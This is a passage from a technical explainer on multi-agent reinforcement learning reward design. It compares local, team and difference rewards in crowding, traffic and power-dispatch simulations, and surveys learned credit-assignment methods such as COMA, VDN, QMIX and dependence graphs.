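| Smaller | G | 4.416 | 0.460 | 9.6 |
| Smaller | D | 0.852 | 0.135 | 6.3 |
| Larger | L | 1.840 | 0.101 | 18.2 |
| Larger | G | 7.359 | 0.460 | 16.0 |
| Larger | D | 0.956 | 0.135 | 7.1 |

In the larger game, a unit of mixture was worth less than half as much to an agent trained on D as to one trained on G. On the scale of the team score, the D teams had unequal weights, about 0.60 on capacity and 0.40 on mixture in the smaller game, and 0.69 and 0.31 in the larger one.

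This changes which outcome on the front is best. In the larger game, the best outcome has four tourists on each outer section at G's exchange rate and six at D's. In the smaller game, it has two tourists on two of the outer sections and four on the other two at G's rate, and four on all of them at D's. A team that followed D perfectly would therefore settle on a slightly different balance from the one the designer specified, though without any waste.

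In these games, that mistake lowers the team score only slightly. On the rescaled score, from 0 to 1, the outcome that D favours is worse than the best one by 0.0005 in the smaller game and 0.003 in the larger. The front has a sharp corner, and a wide range of weights leads to outcomes close to it. In the smaller game, for example, the outcome that D favours is the best one for any exchange rate between about 1.7 and 8.5.

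The exchange rate also has little effect on single moves near the corner. Suppose each outer section in the larger game has four tourists, two of each type, and a tourist of the majority type considers moving from the middle to one of these sections. The move would raise the team's capacity score by 0.042 and lower its mixture score by 0.019. It is not worthwhile if a unit of mixture is worth more than about 2.2 units of capacity, as it is under both G and D.

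The main finding about waste still holds, because dominance doesn't depend on weights. The L and G teams reached outcomes that were worse on both objectives than ones the D teams found, which no choice of scaling can explain. Mannion and colleagues also plotted every team's average performance on the rescaled team score, using G's constants. D did best on this measure even though its agents had trained with a different exchange rate. The exchange rate also can't explain the three missed outcomes, since 16.0 and 7.1 are both far below 400.

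The experiment can't show that D reproduces the designer's balance more faithfully than G, because the two rewards weighted the objectives differently from the start. The same doubt applies to the two-objective bar, where Yliniemi and Tumer also rescaled the objectives for each reward. They did not publish the constants, so nobody can calculate the exchange rates.

Felten and colleagues tested balance directly with L by varying the weights in a traffic game and recording where the team settled. In the game, 4,200 drivers choose among three routes, and each wants a short journey and a low toll. The toll reflects the delay that a driver causes to others. When the drivers cared only about time, they settled at the equilibrium, with an average journey of 18, compared with 15 at the best outcome. Putting even a tenth of the weight on the toll shortened the journeys, and with half or more the drivers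 reached the best outcome.

The weights mattered in this game, but they had a different role from the operator's weights on cost and emissions. With equal weights, a driver's time plus the toll is close to the total delay that the driver adds to the system, which D measures. The toll corrected the drivers' incentives, and raising its weight moved L towards D.

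## Simulated power stations: fuel cost against emissions

The power stations in the opening example are a simplified form of *dynamic economic emissions dispatch*, a standard problem in electrical engineering. The task is to decide how much each generator in a group should produce each hour to meet demand while keeping both fuel cost and pollution low. Mannion and colleagues published results from teams of learning agents on this problem in 2016 and a fuller account in 2018. Both papers use data that Basu published in 2008 for ten generators over 24 hours.

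Unlike the beach game, this problem has no known Pareto front, but it has two features of real control tasks that the crowding games lack. A generator's output in one hour limits what it can do in the next, and when one agent produces less, another generator has to produce more.

### Ten generators and nine agents

A generator that produces P megawatts in a given hour has

cost = a + bP + cP² + |d × sin(e(P_min − P))|

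emissions = α + βP + κP² + η × exp(δP)

where P_min is its lowest permitted output and the other letters are constants. The sine term adds ripples to the cost curve, which represent the effect of opening steam valves one after another. The exponential term makes emissions climb steeply when a generator runs hard. The emissions are sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide, measured in pounds.

Agents control generators 2 to 10. Generator 1 is the *slack generator*, which has no agent and produces whatever is missing:

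slack output = demand + transmission losses − output of the other nine.

In a sample schedule from the 2018 paper, the ten generators together produce about 1,060 megawatts in the first hour and 2,240 in the twelfth.

Each agent observes how much demand has changed since the previous hour and how much its own generator was producing. It then picks one of 101 evenly spaced output levels. Mannion and colleagues first let the agents choose in steps of one megawatt, but the results varied widely and were often poor. With those steps, the smallest generator had 46 possible levels and the largest had 321, so some agents needed far longer than others to try every level.

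Every generator has a minimum and a maximum output, and a limit on how fast its output can change. The simulation removes any choice that would take an agent's own generator past these limits. It doesn't do this for the slack generator. If the agents leave it too much work, it runs beyond its maximum, and the simulation adds a penalty to the team's score. The penalty is a third objective, so for G the reward is

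−(0.225 × cost + 0.275 × 10 × emissions + 0.5 × penalty).

The penalty is much larger than the other two terms. An hour of generation costs roughly $110,000, which contributes about 25,000 to the sum. In the 2016 version, each violation counts as a million, which contributes 500,000 at these weights. The weights on cost and emissions therefore mainly affect the choice among schedules that keep the slack generator within its limits.

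Mannion and colleagues chose the weights with parameter sweeps, looking for a good balance between the objectives, so the weights also don't represent any operator's preference.

Each team trained for 20,000 simulated days, all with the same demand curve, and each method had 50 runs.

### D reduced waste but did not eliminate it

The table combines the average results from both papers. "Sum" and "product" are the two ways of combining the objectives into one reward. The last column, which is in neither paper, adds cost and emissions at the exchange rate the weights imply, about $12 per pound, and leaves out the penalty.

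| Reward | Objectives combined by | Cost ($ million) | Emissions (100,000 lb) | Cost plus weighted emissions ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | sum | 4.113 | 28.827 | 39.35 |
| L | product | 4.115 | 17.661 | 25.70 |
| G + counterfactual as potential | sum | 2.878 | 7.477 | 12.02 |
| G + counterfactual as potential | product | 2.892 | 9.643 | 14.68 |
| G + "Low" bonus | sum | 2.920 | 4.529 | 8.45 |
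| G | sum | 2.765 | 3.910 | 7.54 |
| G | product | 2.761 | 3.979 | 7.62 |
| G + "Mixed" bonus | sum | 2.772 | 3.753 | 7.36 |
| G + "High" bonus | sum | 2.718 | 3.683 | 7.22 |
| D | sum | 2.664 | 3.326 | 6.73 |
| D | product | 2.675 | 3.898 | 7.44 |
| Genetic algorithm (NSGA-II) | – | 2.523 | 3.099 | 6.31 |
| Particle swarm | – | 2.546 | 2.946 | 6.15 |

With the weighted sum, switching from G to D cut cost by 3.6% and emissions by 15%. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. The two papers report identical averages for L, G and D with the weighted sum, so the 2018 paper describes the same experiment, not a replication.

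D led to lower fuel cost and emissions than G, so it reduced waste. D's best single-day schedules also dominated every schedule found with the other rewards.

The teams trained on D still did worse than two search methods on both objectives. Basu's genetic algorithm had 5.3% lower costs and 6.8% lower emissions than D. (Both papers give the cost difference as 4.2%, which doesn't match their tables.) The other method, particle swarm optimisation, moves a population of candidate schedules towards the best ones found so far. By the measure in the last column, D's result is 9% worse than the particle swarm's, and G's is 23% worse.

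The search methods had an easier task in one respect, because they optimised a complete schedule for a single known day. Mannion and colleagues argue that learning agents are still attractive because they can adjust when conditions change.

This experiment doesn't show whether D also reproduced the intended balance between cost and emissions. It used only one set of weights, so we can't tell whether a larger weight on cost would have produced cheaper schedules. Emissions rise more steeply than cost when a generator runs at high output, so lowering that output reduces emissions by more. The larger fall in emissions than in cost therefore doesn't show that D favoured reducing emissions.

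The table also omits the penalty, although the penalty carries half the weight. A schedule could therefore show low fuel cost and emissions while breaking the slack generator's limits. In the sample schedule, which comes from a team trained on D, the slack generator's output drops by 125 megawatts between hours 21 and 22. None of the nine controlled generators changes its output by more than 77 megawatts from one hour to the next.

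#### Sums and products

For G, adding or multiplying the objectives made no significant difference. For D, multiplying them left the cost about the same but raised emissions by 17%, which removed most of D's advantage over G on emissions. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a product of differences could reward an agent for harming both objectives. The 2016 paper doesn't give enough detail about the product to show that this happened.

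### Why the local reward failed

Teams trained on L with the weighted sum cost 1.5 times as much to run as teams trained on D, and emitted 8.7 times as much. Mannion and colleagues attribute this to greed, since each agent minimises its own fuel cost without regard to the system.

The likely mechanism involves the slack generator. Under L, an agent's reward generally rises when its generator produces less, because the generator burns less fuel and emits less. If all nine agents cut their output, the slack generator has to supply the rest. Its cost and emissions don't appear in any agent's local reward, so no agent is rewarded for reducing them.

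The sizes of the two failures support this explanation. Doubling a generator's output at most quadruples the quadratic part of its cost, but it squares the exponential factor in its emissions. If that factor is 20 at 300 megawatts, it is 400 at 600 megawatts. An overloaded slack generator would therefore raise emissions much more than cost, which matches the results. The papers don't include a schedule from a team trained on L, so the explanation is an inference.

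L also differed from the other rewards in that it contained only cost and emissions, because the penalty applies to the slack generator and has no local version. The penalty carried half the weight in the other rewards. L's poor result may come partly from the missing penalty and partly from ignoring the slack generator's cost and emissions, and the experiment can't separate the two.

### Shaping bonuses

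Mannion and colleagues also tested G with three potential-based shaping bonuses. "High" encouraged every agent to run its generator hard, and "Low" encouraged them all to produce little. "Mixed" encouraged generators 2 to 5 to produce little and generators 6 to 10 to run hard. The idea was that some stations should supply the constant part of demand while the others handle the peaks.

None of them matched D. Compared with plain G, High lowered cost by 1.7% and emissions by 5.8%, Mixed left cost unchanged and lowered emissions by 4%, and Low increased cost by 5.6% and emissions by 16%. Plain G also found schedules that dominated all of Low's. Mannion and colleagues had expected Low to put more load on the slack generator, so its poor result also fits the explanation for L's failure.

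#### The counterfactual as a potential

The 2016 paper also tested *counterfactual as potential*, the combination of shaping and D described earlier. If K is the counterfactual score for the current state and K′ the one for the next state, an agent receives

G + γK′ − K.

Since G − K is the difference reward D, this is D plus γK′. The γK′ term depends on what all the other agents do, so it brings back much of the noise that D removes.

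Teams with this reward initially learned faster than those with plain G but ended up worse. With the weighted sum, their costs were 4% higher and their emissions 91% higher. This is consistent with the theory, since shaping can steer a team towards a worse equilibrium. The results also seem to have varied a lot between runs, since the gap between 7.5 and 9.6 in the table's emissions column was not statistically significant.

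### A generator breaks down

In a second experiment, one of the nine controlled generators failed at random after 10,000 simulated days. The remaining agents still had to meet the same demand and had another 10,000 days to adjust.

Teams trained on D settled on a new stable policy much sooner than the others. Teams with the High and Mixed bonuses adapted faster than those with plain G, and L again did poorly. Mannion and colleagues describe these results in the text and plot learning curves for cost. They give no final averages and don't show emissions, so it is unclear whether any team kept its balance between the objectives after the failure.

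Ten thousand days of recovery is about 27 years, so a utility could not wait for its agents to relearn this way on real equipment. They would have to relearn in a simulator.

### What the printed formula rewards

The 2018 paper defines the counterfactual for D by assuming that the agent kept its generator at the previous hour's output. The slack generator would then have produced a different amount, but only the printed formula for the penalty accounts for this, not those for cost and emissions.

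Instead, they take the actual cost of every other generator, *including the slack generator at its actual output*, and add the agent's own cost from the previous hour. When the designer subtracts this from the team's cost, everything except the agent's own generator cancels:

difference in cost = agent's own cost this hour − agent's own cost in the previous hour.

The same happens with emissions. When station 5 cut its output in the opening example, a full difference reward gave it −3. Before any penalty, the printed formula would give it +4, the same as the change in L.

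#### Consequences for alignment

The proof that D ranks an agent's actions in the same order as G requires the agent's action not to affect the subtracted term. Here that term contains the slack generator's actual cost, which depends on the agent's action, so the proof doesn't cover the printed cost and emissions terms, even within a single hour. This problem is separate from the one described earlier, where an agent could gain over several hours by changing its own baseline.

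The consequences become clearer over a whole day. Let f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on be the weighted cost and emissions of one agent's generator in each hour, and f₀ its value just before the day starts. The printed terms give the agent f₀ − f₁ in the first hour, f₁ − f₂ in the second, and so on. With discount factor γ, the total over a long run is

(f₀ − f₁) + γ(f₁ − f₂) + γ²(f₂ − f₃) + … = f₀ − (1 − γ)(f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …).

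Under L, the agent's total is −(f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …). Mannion and colleagues used γ = 0.75, so the printed cost and emissions terms add up to a constant plus a quarter of L. (The last hour of the day counts for more, because no later term offsets it.)

As printed, then, D is a scaled-down local reward combined with a difference reward for the penalty. An agent would gain by leaving work to the slack generator, just as under L, and only the penalty would stop it. D's large advantage over L would come from the penalty, not from better credit for cost and emissions. Its smaller advantage over G would come from lower noise, even though D is misaligned, as with some of the rewards in Wolpert and Lawson's simulations.

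This reading could also explain why D performed so well with the broken generator. The printed cost and emissions terms depend only on the agent's own output, so another generator's failure would affect the agent's reward only through the penalty.

#### The code may differ

The simulation may well have calculated the counterfactual correctly. The 2016 paper describes it only in words, as the team's cost, emissions and violations if the agent had repeated its previous action. A program that fully followed this description would recalculate the slack generator's output when computing all three.

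Other formulas in the 2018 paper appear to contain slips. The potentials labelled "High" and "Low" have probably been swapped, since "High" is largest when output is lowest and "Low" is largest when output is highest. The penalty formula gives no penalty if the slack generator's output falls exactly one megawatt too fast.

Two further training runs would settle the question, one with a fully recalculated counterfactual and one with L plus the difference reward for the penalty. If both matched the published result for D, credit for cost and emissions would have contributed little. Without them, the experiment is good evidence that the reward labelled D worked better than G, but weaker evidence that alignment was the reason.

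### Energy studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied teams of learning agents to much more detailed energy systems, but they have mostly compared learning algorithms. None of the eight studies described here, all from December 2025 or later, appears to compare L, G and D under one fixed set of weights. The studies still show which rewards designers now choose, and some of those choices are relevant to the problems in the dispatch experiment.

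#### One score for everyone

Several designs give every agent the team score. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware AI Data Centers* (Lee, Prabawa and colleagues, 2026) simulates three data centres on a local power grid. One agent divides the computing jobs among the centres, and each centre has an agent that schedules its jobs and controls its cooling. Every agent receives the same reward, a weighted sum of work completed, electricity cost, carbon emissions and dropped jobs. As in the dispatch experiment, the weights come from preliminary trials.

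Lee and colleagues compared four learning methods and reported each part of the score separately. In one of their two test settings, their preferred method cost 10.5% more than MAPPO, a common alternative, but emitted 7.3% less carbon and dropped 419 jobs instead of 10,627. If both methods gave the parts of the score the same weights, the learning algorithm alone changed the balance between them, so a wrong balance isn't always caused by the reward.

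A shared score also doesn't determine how to pay participants that are separate businesses. In *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all the microgrids (small local networks with their own generation) learn from the total operating cost. A Shapley calculation afterwards divides that cost among them. The payments must add up to the total, but they don't affect what the agents learn.

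*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) also uses a shared reward, but adds individual guidance. Its generators must keep the grid's frequency steady and avoid unnecessary cost. During training, a standard optimisation calculates the cheapest way to meet current demand, and each generator's agent receives feedback on whether it is moving towards its part of that solution. This addresses the credit problem without a counterfactual, if the designer can calculate the target.

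The formula for the shared reward adds the square of the frequency error, measured in units of 0.05 hertz, to the fraction by which cost exceeds the minimum. An error of 0.05 hertz therefore counts as much as spending twice the minimum, and an error of 0.005 hertz as much as spending 1% above it.

#### Local costs with a price on the shared limit

L failed in the dispatch experiment partly because it left out a limit that all the agents shared. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) keeps local rewards but adds such a limit. Each building in a district has solar panels and a battery, and its agent minimises the building's own spending on electricity, while the district as a whole must stay below a consumption limit.

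The method attaches a multiplier to that limit, which acts as a penalty on use. It rises while the district uses too much and falls when the district is under the limit. The buildings agree on its value by exchanging messages with their neighbours, so they all face the same penalty. Each building also sets a second multiplier for itself, which ensures that it eventually meets its own demand.

This method is better suited to enforcing a limit than to making a trade-off. The designer states how much consumption is acceptable, and the price adjusts until the district complies. An operator who has already decided that a pound of emissions is worth $12 doesn't need the agents to find a price.

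#### A different job for each agent

Designers can also give each agent a reward for its own role. *Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (2026) simulates a steel plant with wind and solar power, and aims to smooth the power the plant draws from the grid. One agent schedules the furnaces every five minutes, another runs a hydrogen store every 15 minutes, and a third runs a battery every minute. The furnace agent's reward covers production and electricity cost, the hydrogen agent's covers slower imbalances, and the battery agent's covers sudden jumps.

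The paper presents these separate rewards as a remedy for unclear credit. They make each agent's task clearer, but they also change what the team as a whole pursues. Only the furnace agent's reward includes the price of electricity, so the battery agent has no direct reason to charge when power is cheap, even if that would help the plant. Giving electricity cost a larger weight would change the furnace schedule but not the battery's incentives.

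In an energy market, agents may have their own goals that a designer cannot replace. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets* (Levy, Segev and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which a system operator minimises total cost, while private owners of batteries and solar panels maximise their own revenue. The operator can influence the owners only through prices.

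Levy and colleagues judge the outcome by how much energy comes from each source, because the training rewards include extra penalties meant to speed up learning. When the operator learned its own schedule, it used more of the expensive, polluting reserve power than a fixed rule that followed the forecast. When the grid included private batteries, steep prices for large purchases reduced the use of reserves but raised total demand.

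Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026), in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, mix individual and collective goals in one reward. Eight agents trade energy locally, and each receives

own performance × (1 + system health × own contribution) − penalties.

The contribution term includes how much the agent's action reduces the imbalance between supply and demand, so it resembles a difference reward. But because it multiplies the agent's own performance, the relative weight of private and collective goals changes as that performance changes. An agent that is doing well gains more from helping the system than one that is doing badly. If an agent's performance became negative, helping would lower its reward. With a performance of −10, for example, raising the product of health and contribution from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the reward from −11 to −12.

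Salazar-Peña and colleagues tested three learning algorithms under three training schemes, from fully centralised to fully separate. They report that the best fully separate version reached 91.7% of the centralised benchmark's coordination score. Every version's reward included the contribution term, so the result doesn't show how much that term helped.

#### One agent for cost and one for emissions

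*Dual-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Low-Carbon Economic Dispatch in Wind-Integrated Microgrids* (2026) divides the work between two agents by objective instead of by generator. One learns to minimise operating cost, and the other learns to minimise carbon emissions and wasted wind power. Both propose settings for the same generators, and the controller applies a weighted average of the two proposals.

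Weighting actions differs from weighting objectives. Suppose a coal unit and a gas unit can each meet demand alone. Coal costs 10 and emits 20, while gas costs 20 and emits 10. For each unit, 6 of the cost and 6 of the emissions are fixed whenever it runs, regardless of power. The cost agent proposes coal and the emissions agent proposes gas. Averaging their proposals equally runs both units at half power, which costs 21 and emits 21, so the average is worse than either proposal on both cost and emissions.

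Averaging does less harm when costs rise smoothly and both proposals use the same units, as they may in the study's small test system. Even there, the weights on the two agents don't measure the value of a tonne of carbon, because carbon counts in both rewards. The cost agent's reward already includes a carbon price, which starts at $30 per tonne and rises with emissions.

Compared with a single agent trained with the DDPG algorithm, the pair lowered operating cost by 16.8%, emissions by 11.3% and wasted wind power by about 15%. However, the two agents also used different, newer algorithms, PPO and SAC, and the paper acknowledges that neither was tested alone. The gain may therefore come from the algorithms and not from separating the objectives. The controller also adjusted the weights on the two agents during training, so the experiment didn't test whether a fixed preference between cost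 and emissions would have had the intended effect.

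## Learned credit when the team has one score

The power-station simulator had formulas for cost and emissions, so it could recalculate an hour with one generator's output changed. Many systems have no such formulas. The designer sees the team score G after everyone has acted but can't replay the same moment with a different action, and so can't calculate the difference reward D exactly.

Since about 2017, researchers have trained neural networks to estimate the missing numbers, usually through *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, in a simulator or laboratory, the learning program can use the full state of the system and every agent's actions. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations alone and no longer needs the estimates. Most of these methods start from a single team score, so a designer with several goals must first combine them into one score.

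### Averaging over an agent's other options

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, applied the idea behind D to a *critic*. Their method, COMA, trains this network to estimate Q(s, a), the discounted total of future team scores if the agents take joint action *a* in state *s*. Agent *i* then learns from

Aᵢ = Q(s, others, aᵢ) − Σ πᵢ(b) × Q(s, others, b),

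where the sum runs over all the agent's possible actions *b*, and πᵢ(b) is the probability that it picks *b*. This is the aristocrat utility with the critic's estimate in place of G, so the designer doesn't have to choose a default action.

Because Q includes later effects, COMA can correctly credit an agent for repairing the shared pump, which the hourly difference reward could not. The repair lowered the team's score by 1 in the first hour and raised it by 5 in the second. Suppose the agent repairs the pump half the time and the critic is accurate. Without discounting, Q is 4 for repairing and 0 for not repairing, with an average of 2. Subtracting that average gives a credit of +2 for repairing and −2 for not repairing.

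COMA avoids the circularity that Wolpert and Lawson had found in the aristocrat utility, because it adjusts the action probabilities directly, in proportion to Aᵢ. If K is any quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's own action, subtracting it has no effect on the average adjustment:

Σ πᵢ(b) × K × ∇log πᵢ(b) = K × ∇Σ πᵢ(b) = K × ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing all of them equally has no net effect. COMA therefore moves each policy in the same direction, on average, as the team's value would, but with less noise. With an accurate critic, it keeps the designer's weights. It can also get stuck at the same inferior outcomes as a team that learns from G in small steps. Foerster and colleagues prove only that COMA reaches a local optimum, under strict assumptions about the critic.

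The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each of agent *i*'s own actions. For one of the nine power stations, the critic would need 101 outputs instead of about 10¹⁸.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where they couldn't replay a moment with one action changed. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only a small area around it. The table gives the average percentage of battles won.

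| Method | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons and 3 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each critic sees one agent's observations | 56 | 58 | 57 | 19 |
| Central critic, ordinary baseline | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |
| Simple hand-written script | 35 | 66 | 70 | 63 |

The second and third rows differ only in the baseline the method subtracts. The ordinary baseline averages over everyone's actions, while COMA's counterfactual baseline averages over one agent's. Switching to COMA's baseline added 4 to 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in every battle except the one with wraiths. Giving the critic the full state during training helped more, adding 13 to 27 points.

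The team score in these battles was itself a weighted sum, equal to the damage dealt to the enemy minus half the damage taken, plus bonuses for kills and for winning. A larger weight on damage taken would have favored a more cautious team, and COMA's calculation would not have changed that weight. The published results give win rates but not damage dealt or taken, so they can't show whether the teams struck the balance that the score specified.

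### Learning the reward first

Critics are hard to train because they learn partly from their own predictions of later scores, and the right predictions change as the agents' policies change. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, proposed learning the immediate reward instead. Their method has two versions. Dr.Reinforce uses the exact reward formula, and Dr.ReinforceR trains a network R̂ to predict the team's reward *r* from the state and everyone's actions, by minimising

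½ (r − R̂(s, a))².

Each agent then receives

Dᵢ = r − Σ πᵢ(b) × R̂(s, others, b)

at every step and learns from the discounted total.

Castellini and colleagues tested both the exact formula and the learned version with teams of three to eight agents on a 10 × 10 grid, with 10 runs each. In one task, rovers had to spread out over a set of landmarks. In the other, predators had to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. Teams using the exact formula always learned well. The learned version matched it for three rovers but fell behind in larger teams, although it still did better than COMA. With predators, the learned version stayed close to the exact one at every team size, while COMA with five or eight agents did worse than agents that learned independently from the team's reward.

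COMA may have been at a disadvantage because Castellini and colleagues tuned every method's learning rates on teams of three agents and used the same rates for larger teams. But they also measured the networks' errors, and these support their explanation. A counterfactual requires accurate predictions for actions the agents rarely take. The reward network's errors on such actions stayed small for predators but grew with team size for rovers, where the learned version also fell behind.

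Learning the immediate reward creates a problem that their proof doesn't cover. They argue that subtracting the second term leaves the average update unchanged, as in COMA, because that term doesn't depend on the agent's action. This is true in the step when the agent acts, but in later steps the subtracted term depends on a state that the action helped bring about.

The method therefore fails on the pump for the same reason as the hourly difference reward. If the agent can repair the pump only in the first hour and does so half the time, repairing earns −0.5 and not repairing earns +0.5, while the later gain of 5 cancels out. The agent therefore learns not to repair it, even if R̂ is perfect. This flaw would be hard to see in the rover task, because a useful move there raises the team's score at once.

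### Splitting the team's value

*Value decomposition* dispenses with the counterfactual. It learns an estimate of the team's total future score and builds that estimate out of one value per agent. In value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, the parts simply add up:

Q_team = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Qₙ(aₙ).

Each Qᵢ depends only on agent *i*'s own observations and action. Training adjusts all the parts together to minimise

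(r + γ × the highest Q_team in the next state − Q_team)².

Each agent then picks the action with its own highest value, and those choices together give the highest sum.

*QMIX* (2018) replaced the sum with a more flexible function of the agents' values and the state:

Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ, s), with ∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent.

Raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value, so the agents' separate choices still maximise Q_team. A second network uses the full state to set the weights inside *f* and keeps them non-negative.

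The condition resembles alignment, but it ties each agent's value to the *estimate* Q_team rather than the true score. The estimate can be wrong because neither method can represent every pattern of joint results. The table compares the methods on two cases, each with two agents. In the first, two power stations choose between the old and new schedules from the earlier example. In the second, two identical machines have broken down and only one has to work. The team gets 10 if at least one machine works, minus 4 for each repair. The table gives the closest fit each method can achieve if the agents try all combinations equally often.

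| Joint action | True team score | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One old, one new | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Both new | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Neither repairs | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| One repairs | 6 | 3.5 | 4.67 |
| Both repair | 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 |

In the schedule example, both methods lead the stations to the new schedule, which is the best outcome. Under VDN, this depends on exploration, because VDN assigns the new schedule a higher value than the old one only if each station picks it with a probability above 0.375 during training. The same threshold applied to independent learners.

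With the machines, both methods give each agent a higher value for repairing than for doing nothing, so both agents repair and the team gets 2 instead of 6. The best choice for one agent depends on what the other does at the same time, and a single ranking of each agent's actions can't represent that dependence. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for maintenance in general. VDN and QMIX suit systems in which every part has to work, but they can't represent the best joint action when parts are redundant. Independent learners with G or D can at least settle on one repair, because each responds to what the other is currently doing.

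#### When a poor fit changes the balance

VDN can rank the joint actions correctly and still estimate the wrong value for the best one. In a test from *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agent 1 first chooses which of two games the team plays. In the first, the team gets a reward of 7 whatever the agents do. In the second, it gets 8 if both agents pick action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. After 5,000 episodes of random exploration, VDN estimated the best result in the second game at 6.51, so it chose the first game and got 7. QMIX estimated it at 8.00, chose the second game and got 8.

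VDN therefore undervalues results that require coordination, which matters when one objective needs more coordination than another. Suppose the 7 is a cheap schedule that each station can carry out alone, and the 8 is a cleaner schedule that works only if both stations switch together. Neither dominates the other. A team trained with VDN would choose the cheap schedule, even though the cleaner one scores higher under the designer's weights and the team was trained on that score.

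#### What came after

A third method, QTRAN, removes QMIX's restriction by learning an unrestricted team value alongside the one split among agents. QTRAN proved hard to train, and *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that it did poorly on complex StarCraft tasks.

Many newer studies start from MAPPO, which neither computes a counterfactual nor splits the team's value among the agents. Its central critic estimates that value from the full state, and each update can change a policy only slightly. Researchers still test the older methods. *Coordination Matters* (2026) evaluates VDN, QMIX and QTRAN alongside MAPPO. When Le and Ta ran QMIX on a simplified version of the StarCraft battles in January 2026, it performed strongly in every battle.

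### Counting only the rewards an agent can affect

COMA, VDN and QMIX all start with a single team score and estimate how much each agent contributed to it. Le and Ta point out that in many tasks the team score is just the sum of the agents' local rewards. Adding those rewards up and then training a network to separate them again wastes information the designer already had.

Under G, an agent's update includes rewards that it can't influence, which are pure noise, while L leaves out other agents' rewards that it does influence. Le and Ta propose a *dependence graph* to decide which to include. The graph has an arrow from agent *j* to agent *i* whenever *j* can affect what happens to *i* in the next step. The first moment at which *j*'s action could reach *i*, possibly through other agents, is their *meeting time*, T. Agent *j*'s credit for its action then includes agent *i*'s rewards only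 from that time onwards:

credit = Σ over agents *i* of (γᵀ rᵢ at step T + γᵀ⁺¹ rᵢ at step T + 1 + …).

For example, suppose agent 1 can affect agent 2 one step later, and agent 2 can affect agent 3 one step after that. Over three steps, the team receives nine local rewards. Agent 1's first action gets credit for all nine under G, and only for agent 1's three under L. With the graph, it gets credit for agent 1's three, agent 2's last two and agent 3's last one. If the graph is correct, omitting the other three rewards doesn't change the average update, which therefore stays aligned with the team score.

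For the nine power stations, the graph would need to include the tenth station as an agent that receives a reward but makes no choices. Station 5 would then get credit for its own saving of 4 and the tenth station's loss of 7, for a total of −3, the same as under D. The other stations' effects on the tenth would remain as noise.

#### How much noise the graph removes

Le and Ta prove an upper limit on the noise in the team's combined update. With N agents, the limit grows with N² under G. With the graph, it grows with Γ, the sum of γᵀ over all pairs of agents, including each agent paired with itself, where T is the number of steps one agent takes to affect the other. A pair adds 1 if the effect is immediate, about 0.35 if it takes 10 steps and γ is 0.9, and 0 if there is no effect. For 100 agents that never affect one another, Γ is 100 and N² is 10,000, so the graph makes the limit 100 times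 lower. If everyone quickly affects everyone else, the graph barely lowers the limit. Their limit on the number of samples needed falls by the same ratio, though actual training may need far fewer samples than either limit.

Usually nobody knows the graph in advance. Le and Ta estimate it by training one network to predict agent *j*'s action from *j*'s state, and another that also sees agent *i*'s state before and after the action. If the extra information makes the prediction clearly less uncertain, *j*'s action must have affected *i*. They draw an arrow when the second network's uncertainty is below 90% of the first's.

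#### Results

Le and Ta first used a task with a known graph, in which agents spread out over landmarks. Teams trained on G did well when small but poorly when large, and teams trained on L coped better as size increased. Using the graph worked well at every size. The task favours the graph because Le and Ta added random noise to every agent's reward, and G accumulates all of that noise.

The second test was a food-gathering game in which some items needed several agents to collect them. In three of the six scenarios, every agent that helped collect an item earned a local reward according to its level. In the other three, only the highest-level agent that helped earned a reward, and every item needed at least two agents. The table shows the average score over the middle half of the runs, where 1 is a perfect score.

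| Learning method | L | G | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO (each critic sees one agent's observations) | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| MAPPO (central critic) | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The better method varied by scenario, which these averages don't show. L beat G in the first three scenarios, where rewards under G were too rare and noisy, but it failed in two of the three winner-takes-all scenarios because an agent that helped without winning got nothing for it. The rule for dividing the reward didn't affect G. Whether L works can therefore depend on how the reward is divided among agents, even when the team's goal stays the same.

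In the simplified StarCraft battles, the learned graph did not improve performance overall. Le and Ta attribute this to two simplifications. Their method assumes that an agent's own state reveals who can affect it, and it detects the effects of other agents' actions but not of their positions or condition.

### Mixing local and team rewards

A simpler compromise is to give each agent a fixed share *m* of its local reward and a share of the team score:

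reward = m × L + (1 − m) × G.

In Pistonball, a common test environment, a row of pistons has to push a ball to the left. All the pistons receive a reward for the ball's movement, and those near the ball receive an extra one. In Flatland, a railway simulation, each train loses a point for every step until it arrives, and every train gains a point once all of them have arrived. The penalty and the shared reward each have their own weight.

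If G is the sum of the local rewards, the mixture is equal to

agent's own L + (1 − m) × everyone else's L.

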